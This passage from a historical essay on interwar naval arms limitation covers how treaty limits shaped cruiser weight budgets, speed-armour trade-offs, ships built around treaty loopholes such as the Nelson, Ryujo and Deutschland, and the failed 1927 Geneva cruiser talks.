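| Guns, turrets and ammunition | 1,150 tons | four turrets of roughly 190 to 250 tons, plus shells and charges |
| Armour | 1,000 tons | area of each plate multiplied by its thickness |
| Equipment, crew and stores | 600 tons | typical for a crew of just over 600 |
| Standard displacement | 9,100 tons | |

Nearly half the ship's weight went into the hull, which had to be long to reach high speed and strong enough not to break in a heavy sea. The engines weighed more than twice as much as the armour. Designers could not save much weight on the guns either, because a ship with fewer guns than its rivals would have lost the advantage of building to the limit. Armour was the easiest to cut, since the ship could float, steam and shoot without it.

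A thousand tons of armour gives a cruiser little protection. A square foot of steel one inch thick weighs about 41 pounds, so one inch over a deck 200 feet long and 60 feet wide weighs nearly 220 tons. In the *Pensacola*, the deck over the engines was an inch thick and the side belt there was 2.5 inches, rising to 4 inches beside the magazines. According to Navypedia's *Pensacola heavy cruisers*, this protected the engines and magazines against a destroyer's 5.1-inch shells at medium range. The ship was vulnerable at any range to 8-inch shells, the size its own guns fired. None of the first treaty cruisers could withstand guns of the size they carried.

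Designers also looked for weight that might not count toward the limit. Sims and colleagues report that American sketches put drinking water in the overhanging backs of the turrets, where a counterweight was needed anyway, on the theory that standard displacement might exclude it. That theory was doubtful, because the treaty's definition included fresh water for the crew.

### The price of three knots

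Engine power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so the *Pensacola*'s designers could have gained a lot of armour by accepting a slower ship. At 29.5 knots instead of 32.5, the power needed falls to about three-quarters:

(29.5 ÷ 32.5)³ ≈ 0.75

If power rises with the cube of speed, the ship would have needed about 80,000 horsepower for 29.5 knots, instead of 107,000 for 32.5. At 45 pounds of machinery per horsepower, this would have saved about 540 tons, enough to increase the armour by half or to thicken the deck over the engines from 1 inch to nearly 3.5. Reaching 35.5 knots would have added about 650 tons of machinery, almost two-thirds of the weight of all the armour. The cube rule probably understates both amounts, because wave resistance rises sharply near top speed.

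The British had to choose between speed and armor for the *Kent*. The Admiralty wanted 33 knots, and the director of naval construction, its chief ship designer, had intended to leave out the side belt. They compromised on 31.5 knots and a belt one inch thick. By the cube rule, the lower speed saved about 12,000 horsepower, or 240 tons of machinery. That weight was roughly enough for the belt, since 240 tons of inch-thick steel covers about 13,000 square feet, or both sides of the ship over a length of 300 feet and a height of 22.

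The US Navy's General Board thought a cruiser working with the fleet could manage with 27 to 32 knots, but one protecting or attacking merchant ships needed 32 to 34 knots. Speed also offered some defence against torpedoes, as Hurd pointed out, because a fast, zigzagging ship is hard to hit. And it let a cruiser keep away from battlecruisers, the only ships in service that could both outgun and catch it.

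### The first four classes

| | *Pensacola* | *Kent* | *Duquesne* | *Trento* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | United States | Britain | France | Italy |
| Declared standard tons | 9,100 | 9,750–9,870 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual standard tons | 9,100 | 9,750–9,870 | about 10,000 | about 10,340 |
| 8-inch guns | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Side belt | 2.5–4 inches | 1 inch | none | 2.8 inches |
| Horsepower | 107,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 150,000 |
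| Designed speed | 32.5 knots | 31.5 knots | 34 knots | 36 knots |

Scaling up the *Pensacola*'s power by the cube rule gives about 122,000 horsepower for the *Duquesne*'s speed and 145,000 for the *Trento*'s, close to what the French and Italians installed. The same calculation gives 97,000 for the *Kent*, which needed only 80,000. The *Kent*'s longer hull probably explains part of the difference. It was 630 feet long, about 45 feet longer than the *Pensacola*'s, and a longer hull makes less wave resistance at the same speed. British designers thus put into the hull some of the weight that the Americans used for engines.

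The long hull suited a ship meant for distant trade routes. It stood high out of the water, which helped in bad weather, and had room for as much as 3,400 tons of oil, against about 2,100 in the *Pensacola*. The treaty limit excluded that oil, and a fully loaded *Kent* displaced more than 13,400 tons. Other decisions used up weight that the limit included. The Admiralty wanted the 8-inch guns to fire at aircraft as well as ships, so the turrets could raise them to 70 degrees, but the turrets could not turn fast enough to follow an aeroplane. To save weight, the navy left out the two eight-barrelled anti-aircraft guns in the original design and fitted four old single guns instead. It still put up to 4.4 inches of armour around the magazines, since a shell there could destroy the ship in a moment.

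In the *Pensacola*, the American designers narrowed the ends of the hull to save weight and gain speed. The bow and stern were then too narrow for the base of a three-gun turret, so the designers put two-gun turrets there and the heavier three-gun turrets above and behind them, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

France planned its cruisers with a war against Italy in mind. Both navies expected to fight in the Mediterranean, where a cruiser was rarely far from a port, so they could give up range for speed. Engvig, in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*, explains that French officers planned to raid Italian sea routes with groups of fast ships, and saw cruisers as a way to make up for their small allowance of battleships. The *Duquesne* and its sister *Tourville* had almost no protection. The French navy asked for 21 treaty cruisers but completed only seven, because the government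 was short of money and the dockyards were slow.

The Italian *Trento* was faster still, and its belt was more than twice as thick as the *Kent*'s. This was possible partly because it exceeded the limit by about 340 tons, though the later Italian *Zara* class exceeded it by much more. The *Trento* impressed French planners so much that they began to design a small, fast capital ship to hunt it.

### Ships that came out too light

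The first eight American treaty cruisers, two of the *Pensacola* class and six *Northamptons*, were each about 1,000 tons under the limit, and together wasted nearly enough tonnage for another cruiser. Sims and colleagues find that, fully loaded, the *Salt Lake City* was 900 tons lighter than designed and the *Northampton* 600 tons lighter. They attribute the difference to the navy's designers deliberately overestimating weights as a precaution. The *Northamptons* were already under construction by the time anyone had weighed a finished ship.

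The caution came from fear of breaking the treaty. *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, an early-1930s press report, explains that the designers left a large margin in case the finished ships exceeded 10,000 tons, and that the navy also paid bonuses to shipbuilders who saved weight. The builders responded by using lightweight metals and far more electric welding than before. A ship's displacement became certain only when it was nearly finished, and removing armour or guns at that stage would have been costly. The title of the August 1929 *Indianapolis* contract specified a cruiser "of not exceeding 10,000 tons standard displacement" (Naval History and Heritage Command's *Contract for the Construction of Indianapolis Light Cruiser No. 35* (1929)).

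The unused weight could have roughly doubled the *Pensacola*'s armour. The press report similarly says that the first eight cruisers could have been as well protected as the ten that followed. By the time it appeared, the 1930 treaty had limited the United States to eighteen 8-inch cruisers, so the navy could not use the spare tonnage to build another. Designers in other countries who were less afraid of the limit fitted more into ships of the same declared weight. Sims and colleagues observe that navies faced no consequences when they eventually completed overweight ships.

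The light ships were also uncomfortable and fragile. They were too stiff, meaning they snapped upright quickly after leaning over, so they rolled fast and deep. In early 1931 the rolling broke the *Salt Lake City*'s topmast, which carried the long-range radio aerial. Firing all three guns of a turret together damaged the hull. Time magazine reported trouble with the sternposts, the heavy frames that support the rudder, in five of the eight ships. Sailors called the ships "tinclads", a joke on the ironclads of the previous century.

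### Buying armour back

By the late 1920s, designers knew that the first treaty cruisers had too little armour, and they found several ways to fit more within the 10,000-ton limit.

The French made room for armour mainly by giving up speed. The four *Suffren*-class ships had about 90,000 horsepower instead of the *Duquesne*'s 120,000 and made 32 knots instead of 34. At 45 pounds per horsepower, the smaller engines saved about 600 tons. The first two ships had a narrow 2-inch belt beside the engines, and the other two had an armoured box around the engines inside the hull. The last French treaty cruiser, the *Algérie* of 1931, was slightly slower again and had much thicker armour. Engvig considers it one of the best treaty cruisers of its generation, along with the Italian *Zaras*, though the *Zaras* were far heavier than Italy declared.

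American designers kept their cruisers' speed and looked for ways to save weight in the layout. The *Northampton* class had nine guns in three turrets, instead of the *Pensacola*'s ten guns in four. Giving up one gun removed a turret, its armour and the length of hull beneath it. The *New Orleans* class was then about 22 feet shorter than the preceding *Portland* class and had a belt that covered less of the ship's side. With less area to protect, the designers could make the belt 5 inches thick and the main armoured deck 2.25 inches.

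The *New Orleans* design was so much better that the navy tried to change ships it had already ordered. According to History of War's *Portland Class Heavy Cruisers*, the navy had planned five ships of the *Portland* class but completed only two. Private yards held the contracts for those two, and altering the contracts would have cost too much. The other three were to be built in navy yards, which could switch to the new design cheaply.

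New construction methods saved weight throughout the ship. In a riveted hull, adjoining steel plates overlap so that rivets can go through both, which doubles the steel along every seam. Welders could join plates edge to edge without the overlap. Shipyards also used aluminium for fittings and light structures, and in the 1930s engineers brought in smaller boilers that worked at higher pressure. For the *Brooklyn* class of light cruisers, which followed the 1930 treaty, American designers ran most of the hull's stiffening beams lengthwise instead of across the ship and used more high-grade steel. They estimated these two changes would free 280 tons for protection.

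Armour could also strengthen the hull. Shipbuilders usually made thick armour with a hard, brittle outer face and bolted it to the hull over a layer of teak. Armour fitted this way added weight to the hull but no strength. From about 1912, British builders had a steel tough enough throughout its thickness to serve as light armour. In the *Arethusa* they riveted it directly into the ship's side, where it helped hold the hull together and keep water out. Japanese designers adopted the idea for their cruisers of the early 1920s. Sims and colleagues think the gain in strength was modest, because a ship bends mostly at its deck and bottom. They think more of the weight saving came from leaving out the teak and bolts.

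Hulls this light had little strength to spare for later additions. In 1938 the British began rebuilding the *London* with a 3.5-inch belt and new superstructures. The extra weight overstressed the hull and cracked the upper deck. When the dockyard reinforced the deck, the strain moved lower and cracks opened below the waterline. Repairs went on until 1943.

The British added a 4.5-inch armour belt to the *Kents* in the mid-1930s, which took them over the 10,000-ton limit. The ships had been only 150 to 250 tons under it, and the navy cut down the stern of two of them by a deck to offset the new weight. The naval historian H. Trevor Lenton still estimates that the *Kent* came out at about 10,600 tons, and doubts that the Admiralty ever told the government. Another historian, Leo Marriott, puts it at 10,300 tons and writes that the powers unofficially accepted an extra 300 tons after a refit.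 Navypedia gives about 10,900 tons for the class in its final form, by which time the treaty had lapsed.

### How the thin ships fared in the war

Sir William Berry, who had just retired as Britain's director of naval construction, wrote in 1931 that one well-placed salvo of 8-inch shells would put a British treaty cruiser out of action. A newspaper asked whether the *Canberra* and *Australia* were death traps (*Royal Navy Cruisers*). An unnamed authority replied in the United Press Association's *Britain's New Cruisers* that designers had to sacrifice either speed or armour, and that the cruisers Britain lost in the First World War were heavily armoured.

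American losses do not clearly support Berry. Japan sank three of the eight ships with the thinnest armour, none of them from the two *Pensacolas* and all three from the six *Northamptons*. It also sank one of the two *Portlands* and three of the seven *New Orleans* class, which had the best armour (History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*). Better armour did not guarantee survival, but the numbers are far too small to show that it made no difference, especially as the three *New Orleans* ships all sank after a single night action.

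That action, off Savo Island in August 1942, is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. A Japanese cruiser force surprised the *Canberra* and three *New Orleans*-class ships at night. About two dozen shells hit the *Canberra* within a few minutes and knocked out all its power, much as Berry had feared, and the Allies had to sink it. But the three American ships, with belts five times as thick, also sank. Surprise, accurate fire at close range and torpedoes overwhelmed all four.

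Many of the other losses came from weapons that a thicker belt would not have stopped. Torpedoes sank the *Northampton*, *Chicago* and *Indianapolis*. Japanese dive bombers sank the British *Cornwall* and *Dorsetshire* in April 1942, and Italian explosive motorboats wrecked the *York* at Crete. At Cape Matapan in 1941, British battleships destroyed the *Zara* and *Fiume*, two of the best-armoured treaty cruisers, with 15-inch guns at very short range. No treaty cruiser could have carried enough armour to resist those shells. French crews scuttled four of their country's seven treaty cruisers at Toulon in 1942 to keep them from the Germans.

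The *Salt Lake City* was as thinly armoured as any American cruiser. Three shells hit it off Cape Esperance in October 1942, and repairs lasted until February. In March 1943 it fought a long daylight gun battle with Japanese heavy cruisers near the Komandorski Islands, the kind of fight its designers had expected it to lose. It took four more hits and survived, but did not return to service until October. Thicker armour might have shortened the roughly ten months it spent under repair. A thicker belt would have been little help against the torpedo that put its sister *Pensacola* out of action for nearly a year.

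## Ships designed around the definitions and gaps

Most cruiser designers accepted the 10,000-ton limit and tried to fit as much as they could within it. For a few ships, navies instead looked for weight they could leave out of the count, or for a kind of ship the rules did not cover. Unlike a breach, which exceeds a limit, this kind of avoidance keeps to the limit's wording while defeating its purpose. In practice the two were sometimes hard to tell apart.

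| | Rule | Design | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nelson*, *Rodney* (Britain) | Standard displacement excluded fuel and reserve feed water | Water-filled protection against torpedoes | 2,870 tons per ship |
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* (United States) | A navy could add 3,000 tons of protection to an existing ship | Protection added during the first construction | 3,000 tons per ship |
| *Ryujo* (Japan) | Only a ship above 10,000 tons counted as a carrier | A carrier of 7,900 tons | 48 aircraft outside Japan's carrier total |
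| *Deutschland* (Germany) | The Treaty of Versailles capped armoured ships at 10,000 tons but did not cap their guns | Six 11-inch guns on a cruiser-sized hull | Guns 3 inches larger than a treaty cruiser's |

### The water in the *Nelson*

Britain used its exemption from the building holiday for the battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which it began in December 1922. They were about 10,000 tons lighter than the battlecruisers Britain had given up, but carried the same nine 16-inch guns. People called them the Cherry Tree class, after the tree in the George Washington legend, because the Washington treaty had cut them down. To save weight, the designers accepted a top speed of 23 knots, laid the decks in fir instead of teak, and put all three turrets ahead of the bridge so that a short stretch of thick armour could cover the magazines.

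Below the waterline, each ship had an empty compartment along the side and a water-filled one behind it. If a torpedo exploded, the gas would expand into the empty space, while the water stopped fragments and spread the pressure over the steel bulkhead behind. The designers wanted the system to withstand a 750-pound charge. According to Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson*, the water weighed 2,870 tons, made the ship float 23 inches deeper and slowed it by about a third of a knot. The British left the water out of the 35,000-ton limit, arguing that it was not part of the ship's standard load. They also tried to hide the arrangement from the other powers, but most of them worked it out.

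Naval Gazing gives no source for the concealment, but the weights fit the ships' published dimensions. A 1925 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, gave the official waterline length as 702 feet, and the beam was 106 feet. For 2,870 tons to sink a ship of that size by 23 inches, its outline at the waterline would have to fill about 70 per cent of a rectangle of the same length and beam, which is reasonable for a hull with tapering ends. The usual full-load figure for the *Nelson*, about 37,800 tons, evidently omits the water, because fuel alone makes up 3,800 of the 4,500 tons above standard displacement. With the compartments flooded, a fully loaded *Nelson* displaced more than 40,000 tons.

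Leaving out the water used for torpedo protection gave the designers another 2,870 tons on paper, but the finished ships were lighter than planned, at about 33,300 and 33,700 tons. Counting the water would have put them 1,200 to 1,600 tons over the limit. The British case for excluding it looks weak, because it was neither fuel nor reserve feed water, and the definition counted what a ship would carry in war, when it would need that protection.

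The treaty probably did not prompt the idea of using liquid layers to protect against torpedoes. American battleships designed during the First World War already had them, and theirs could hold fuel oil, which the treaty did not count toward a ship's tonnage. British designers would have wanted something similar on a ship of any size.

Saving weight made the turrets unreliable at first and slow to load, and left the ships so lightly built that the blast of their own guns could damage them. But in May 1941 the *Rodney* fired about 380 heavy shells at the German battleship *Bismarck* without serious structural damage, and Naval Gazing considers the *Rodney* and its sister ship *Nelson* substantially more useful than Britain's older battleships.

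### Three thousand tons for two American carriers

The US Navy chose the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* for its two carrier conversions because they were the most complete of its six unfinished battlecruisers. Article IX allowed each conversion up to 33,000 tons, an exception that Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, had proposed. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* reproduces a preliminary plan from February 1922, the month the treaty was signed, with a "normal" displacement of 38,830 tons and a treaty displacement of exactly 33,000. The treaty displacement rose to nearly 36,000 tons as the design developed.

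The designers could have met the limit by halving the engine power. Because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, this would have cut the speed from 33.25 knots to about 26.4, and the navy refused to consider it. Instead, the navy turned to the treaty's 3,000-ton allowance for protecting old ships against submarines and aircraft.

The wording, as Harding and Hughes print it, did not fit the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* well. It applied to "retained" ships that a navy was reconstructing, and to "existing tonnage", but these two ships were unfinished and neither was on the list of ships the United States could retain. The negotiators apparently had in mind ships that would need more protection as they aged. The Americans argued that they could add the protection while still building the two ships, and no other government challenged them.

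The navy also gained by counting the two ships at less than their real weight. According to a carrier history published by the Federation of American Scientists, they used up 66,000 tons of the American allowance and left 69,000 for later carriers. At their real weight of 36,000 tons each, they would have left 63,000.

In 1927 the navy proposed to divide the remaining 69,000 tons into five carriers of 13,800 tons each, because it wanted as many flight decks as it could get from a fixed total. It built only one ship of about that size, the *Ranger*, completed in 1934, which proved too small and slow for the war in the Pacific. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* did so well in annual exercises that the navy became convinced of the value of large carriers.

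Without the treaty, both ships would have been battlecruisers. The navy already wanted carriers and would have built some eventually, but probably not two of this size by 1927. Finishing each hull as a carrier would cost an estimated $22.4 million, compared with $27.1 million for a new ship. The 1936 naval treaty limited new carriers to 23,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, which ruled out building more like these.

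### The *Ryujo*

A carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward a navy's carrier total. Japan had already committed about 54,000 of its 81,000 tons to two conversions, the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. In November 1929 it began building the *Ryujo*, a carrier of 7,900 tons that would not count against the remaining 27,000.

To keep the weight down, the designers gave the *Ryujo* a light hull, a single hangar and no armour except some plating beside the engines and magazines. During construction the navy doubled the number of aircraft it wanted aboard to 48, so the designers stacked a second hangar on the first. The ship's side now rose 49 feet above the water instead of 15, on a hull only 67 feet wide. The 1930 London treaty, which closed the gap for small carriers while the ship was still under construction, may have encouraged the navy to add the second hangar, since it now had to make the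 most of every ton.

The *Ryujo* had room for about six aircraft per thousand tons, while the *Lexington*, designed for 78 aircraft, had room for just over two. But the Japanese ship was top-heavy, and within a year of its completion the navy put it back in dock to add ballast and bulges. A typhoon in 1935 flooded the hangar and damaged the bridge, and another refit followed. By 1936 the ship's standard displacement had reached 10,400 tons, above the 10,000-ton threshold that Japan had meant it to stay under. It could operate only 37 aircraft at a time, or fewer than four per thousand tons, and one of its two lifts was too small for most of the navy's newer aircraft.

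Japan had already begun a small carrier, the *Hosho*, before the Washington conference. The treaty's exemption for carriers of 10,000 tons or less then gave it a reason to try to fit a large air group into a very small hull, which made the *Ryujo* a poor ship.

After 1930 Japan also prepared carriers outside its tonnage limit. It built the *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* as seaplane tenders, which supported aircraft that landed on water, but designed them for easy conversion. During the Second World War it turned them into carriers for 30 aircraft each.

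### The *Deutschland*

Germany did not sign the Washington treaty. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had already reduced its active fleet to six old battleships, six light cruisers and 24 destroyers and torpedo boats, with no submarines. Article 190, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, allowed Germany to replace a battleship after twenty years with an "armoured ship" of up to 10,000 tons. The article did not mention guns, but an Allied commission had authority over the armament of new ships. The German navy chose 11-inch guns over 12-inch guns partly to avoid provoking the Allies.

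The Allies had assumed that Germany could build only slow coast-defence ships on 10,000 tons. German designers did sketch a heavily armoured ship with four 15-inch guns and a speed of 22 knots, but they also sketched a 32-knot cruiser with eight 8.1-inch guns. The *Deutschland*, which the government authorised in November 1928, came between these designs, with six 11-inch guns and a speed of 26 knots. The British called it a pocket battleship.

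The *Deutschland*'s lower speed freed much of the weight needed for its guns. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so the *Pensacola* would have needed about 55,000 horsepower for 26 knots instead of its 107,000. At 45 pounds of machinery per horsepower, that would have saved more than 1,000 tons. The *Deutschland* had about 53,000 horsepower. Its builders welded more than 90 per cent of the hull, which cut the hull's weight by 15 per cent. Its diesel engines gave it a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots.

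Germany could also spend freely on each ship, because Versailles set no limit on cost. Papers Past's *Succeeds Preussen*, a 1931 newspaper article, put the price at £4 million or more, nearly twice that of a British treaty cruiser. The *Deutschland* still came to about 10,600 tons, so part of its advantage came from exceeding the Versailles tonnage limit.

No treaty cruiser could match the *Deutschland*'s guns. Its 11-inch shells weighed 660 pounds each, against 260 for an American 8-inch shell. It could fire nearly 4,000 pounds of shells in one salvo, against 2,600 for the ten guns of the *Pensacola*, and its guns reached about 8,000 yards farther. The Washington powers could not copy it, because a ship with such guns would have counted as a capital ship and fallen under the building holiday. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on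 NavWeaps, extended the holiday through 1936.

According to a March 1931 report in Papers Past, the *Deutschland* could outrun any capital ship except a battlecruiser and overpower anything weaker than a battleship. A treaty cruiser was fast enough to escape it, but doing so would leave a convoy unprotected.

Its armour, however, was no better than a cruiser's, with a side belt about 3 inches thick. Several cruisers together could be a match for a pocket battleship, although a single treaty cruiser was not. In December 1939 three British cruisers fought its sister ship, the *Admiral Graf Spee*, off the River Plate in South America. Only the *Exeter* had 8-inch guns, and the *Graf Spee* put it out of action. But the German ship was also damaged, its engines were in poor condition, and its captain believed false reports that British reinforcements had arrived, so he scuttled it outside Montevideo.

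The design had political effects long before then. Germany offered to stop work on the first ship in exchange for admission to the Washington system with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused to reopen the Treaty of Versailles. By May 1929, according to Papers Past, French and Italian naval authorities were reconsidering their building plans.

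France and Italy had more room to respond to the *Deutschland* than the other Washington powers, because each still had the right to lay down 70,000 tons of battleships. The journalist John D. Grant reported after the ship's launch in 1931 that French experts thought it the greatest small fighting ship ever built. He also reported that France planned ships of 23,333 tons, each a third of this allowance. The first of the new French ships, the *Dunkerque*, eventually grew to 26,500 tons.

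The 1936 treaty closed the gap by setting a minimum size of 17,500 tons for new capital ships of the ordinary type. In 1937, Germany accepted an agreement based on that treaty.

Welding and diesel engines would have spread without any treaty, but a navy free to choose would hardly have put 11-inch guns on a 10,000-ton ship. The *Deutschland* was so threatening only because the Washington treaty limited foreign cruisers to 8-inch guns.

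### Destroyers, submarines and aircraft

The treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of destroyers and submarines, and its 10,000-ton ceiling on each ship was too far above their normal size to matter. John Jordan's *Warships After Washington* finds that France and Japan took particular advantage of this in the 1920s to compensate for their smaller battle fleets.

| Destroyer class | Ships | First begun | Standard tons | Main guns |
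|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaguar* (France) | 6 | 1922 | about 2,130 | five 5.1-inch |
| *Guépard* (France) | 6 | 1927 | about 2,440 | five 5.5-inch |
| *Aigle* (France) | 6 | 1928 | about 2,440 | five 5.5-inch |
| *Fubuki* (Japan) | 24 | 1926 | about 1,750 | six 5-inch |
| A class (Britain) | 8 | 1928 | about 1,350 | four 4.7-inch |

The French ships were more than 50 per cent heavier than the British ones. France also built 26 destroyers of ordinary size during the decade. Japan gave the *Fubuki* class nine torpedo tubes and six guns, hoping that better ships would make up for having fewer. The 60 per cent ratio gave Japanese officers another reason to look for strength outside the battle fleet.

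Large destroyers had other origins, though. Germany had built some of more than 2,000 tons with 5.9-inch guns at the end of the war, and France and Italy each received one as a prize. Rivalry between France and Italy also led them to build large destroyers. Italy answered the *Jaguars* with twelve large destroyers and four light cruisers fast enough to catch the French ships. The two countries would probably have competed in this way under any treaty that left destroyers out.

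The treaty did not limit total destroyer tonnage, so navies that wanted more destroyers could build them. But the United States began none between 1922 and 1931 because it had more than 200 left over from the war.

Submarines followed a similar pattern. Britain had failed to get them abolished or even, as Moretz explains, kept too small for offensive use. France then planned the *Redoutable* class, which eventually reached 31 ocean-going boats. In 1927 it began the *Surcouf*, a submarine of nearly 2,900 tons with two 8-inch guns, the largest guns the treaty allowed on anything but a capital ship. By 1930 Japan had about 78,000 tons of submarines built or under construction, nearly 50 percent more than the 54,000 that Hughes had first proposed for it. Many of Japan's boats had the range and surface speed to attack an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

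French officers had argued since the 1880s that torpedo craft were the best weapon for a navy that could not afford the largest battle fleet, so the treaty strengthened an old preference. The treaty had more influence on Japan's submarine building, because submarines that could sink battleships before the main battle might make up for Japan's lower tonnage ratio. The 1930 treaty limited submarines and American, British and Japanese destroyers, but left French and Italian destroyers unrestricted.

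Naval aviation grew fastest in the United States. In 1926 Congress authorised a five-year programme to give the navy 1,000 aircraft. Britain's carrier force had only about 150 at the end of the decade. By the end of 1930 Britain had six carriers, the United States and Japan had three each, and France had one. Four of these thirteen ships, the *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, used hulls that would otherwise have been scrapped under the treaty.

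The treaty therefore sped up carrier aviation by supplying large hulls cheaply, but carrier development had already begun. Britain had finished a carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the American and Japanese navies were working on their first carriers before the conference met. Better engines and airframes would have made naval aircraft more dangerous under any treaty. Neither the 1930 nor the 1936 treaty limited how many aircraft a navy could have.

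## Attempts to limit cruisers: Geneva 1927 and London 1930

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference in Geneva, where he hoped to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France refused, partly because it feared having to accept parity with Italy again, and Italy also refused. The American, British and Japanese delegates met from 20 June to 4 August but did not agree on a treaty.

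Britain and the United States had prepared badly for the Geneva conference. Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, finds that the Admiralty meant to surprise the Americans with its own plan in open session. The American admiral Hilary Jones had talked with the Admiralty twice in the preceding months and believed that Britain would accept the Washington ratio for every type of ship, but the Admiralty thought it had left the number of cruisers open.

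### Seventy cruisers

The Admiralty reached its figure of 70 cruisers by allowing five for every three battleships, or 25 for a fleet of fifteen, and adding 45 to protect trade, based on the length of the sea routes and the amount of shipping on them. The same method gave the United States 47 cruisers and Japan 21. Britain proposed to apply the 5:5:3 ratio only to 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. Smaller cruisers would be limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, but each navy could build as many as it needed. Britain wanted 15 large cruisers and 55 small ones; it then had 62 cruisers built or under construction.

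The Americans wanted a single total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each of the two largest navies, with no new limit on the size of individual ships. They had few overseas bases and preferred large, long-range cruisers. When the British finally named their figure, the Americans raised their offer to 400,000 tons, but reserved the right to build 25 large cruisers within that total.

No single total could suit both navies:

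| Cruiser total | A fleet that fits it | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tons | 30 of 10,000 tons | 30 |
| 400,000 tons | American plan: 25 of 10,000 tons and, for example, 20 of 7,500 | 45 |
| 400,000 tons | Admiralty's estimate for Britain: 12 of 10,000 tons and 35 of 8,000 | 47 |
| 562,500 tons | British demand: 15 of 10,000 tons and 55 of 7,500 | 70 |
| 562,500 tons | An American fleet of large cruisers only | 56 |

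Under a 400,000-ton limit, Britain could have had the seventy cruisers it thought it needed only by making the 55 small ones about 4,500 tons each, not much bigger than the light cruisers of 1914. The higher limit Britain wanted would have allowed the United States the same total tonnage, enough to build 56 treaty cruisers to Britain's fifteen and have a much more powerful fleet than it had.

The British delegates announced that they accepted parity with the United States, but many ministers in London did not. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, argued that Britain needed its navy to survive while the United States wanted one only for prestige, so equal fleets would in effect make the Americans supreme. He also thought seventy cruisers were more than Britain needed. When the Cabinet discussed parity on 4 July, someone pointed out that British cruisers had to be spread around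 the world, while the Americans could concentrate theirs. Ministers also worried that if the Americans built seventy cruisers, Japan would claim about fifty, and the Admiralty would then want more than seventy.

### The quarrel over guns

A compromise looked possible in mid-July, when junior delegates drafted a plan that gave Britain and the United States 550,000 tons each for cruisers and destroyers combined. It allowed them twelve large cruisers each and Japan eight, and limited all later cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. Britain and Japan soon agreed on lower totals of 500,000 and 325,000 tons. But the British Cabinet called its delegates home, and on 26 July ministers decided by ten to six to insist on a 6-inch limit for smaller cruisers until 1936.

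The Americans would not sign a treaty that kept 8-inch guns out of their new cruisers. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg said that without bases, 6-inch cruisers would be of little use for protecting American merchant ships. His delegates also mentioned Britain's many liners, which could mount 6-inch guns in wartime. In the last days of the conference, Japan suggested a short treaty that would mostly have held navies to their existing programmes. The Americans insisted on a limit of 400,000 tons for British cruisers, and the conference ended.

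Szudarek traces the dispute mainly to the law of blockade. Britain expected to stop neutral ships from trading with its enemies in a future war, and the United States, which expected to be neutral, wanted cruisers that could protect its ships from a British blockade. This would explain why the Americans cared so much about outgunning small British cruisers. The evidence is partly indirect because the American delegates never explained at Geneva what they needed their cruisers for.

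American newspapers largely blamed Britain, with help from William Shearer, a lobbyist whose clients, American shipbuilders, stood to gain from new cruiser contracts. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982) describes how Shearer handed out brochures to reporters at Geneva, who based much of their coverage on them. His role became a scandal in August 1929, when he sued three companies for more than $250,000 in unpaid fees. A Senate committee investigated, and the new president, Herbert Hoover, welcomed the publicity because it embarrassed opponents of naval limits.

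Shearer may have made Americans less willing to accept a compromise, but he probably did not cause the conference to fail. The Cabinet minutes and telegrams that Szudarek quotes show that the two governments disagreed about tonnage and guns for their own reasons. Kellogg had learned of Shearer's employers in December 1927 and kept quiet. He later maintained that Shearer had been unimportant, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

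After Geneva, Britain began only one of the three cruisers it had planned for that year, while the United States sought to expand its cruiser force. A bill of December 1927 proposed 25 more 10,000-ton cruisers, and Congress approved 15 in 1929. With the eight already under construction, this would give the navy 23.

### The yardstick

Hughes had asked American naval officers for a "yardstick" of naval strength as early as 1921, according to Braisted. The American diplomat Hugh Gibson revived the idea in April 1929, when he told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that a formula could compare different ships by their displacement, age and gun calibre. An old ship or one with small guns would count for less than its tonnage, so a navy with many such ships could have a larger total tonnage without being stronger. Gibson told a British official that the formula was "ready in the President's safe",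 but Hall finds that it did not exist.

The Americans spent the summer trying to produce a formula for comparing warships. The State Department confirmed by telegram that it should count displacement, guns and age. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, treated protection and speed as secondary, so a cruiser with no side armour would have counted the same as one with a 5-inch belt. In July he proposed weighting ships by size in three groups: destroyers, cruisers of up to 5,000 tons, and cruisers of 5,000 to 10,000 tons. The value of a ton changed by a factor of 0.9 from each group to the next.

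Hall's account is inconsistent about the direction. His description has each ton of a large cruiser counting as 0.9 tons of small cruiser, and each of those as 0.9 tons of destroyer. For a 10,000-ton cruiser this gives:

10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 tons of small cruisers

9,000 × 0.9 = 8,100 tons of destroyers

But in Hall's example, 8,100 tons of large cruisers equal 9,000 tons of small cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers, so a 10,000-ton cruiser counts as about 11,100 tons of small ones. This second version fits the American aim of having larger ships make up for a smaller total. The Australian Press Association's *Reduction of Sea Power*, an August 1929 news report, also predicted that the formula would give a low value to cruisers meant for policing the seas.

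The General Board rejected Stimson's weights. It argued that destroyers and cruisers did different jobs and could not be compared, and that no calculation could predict how ships would fare in battle. It also feared that recognising two kinds of cruiser would force the navy to build the smaller kind.

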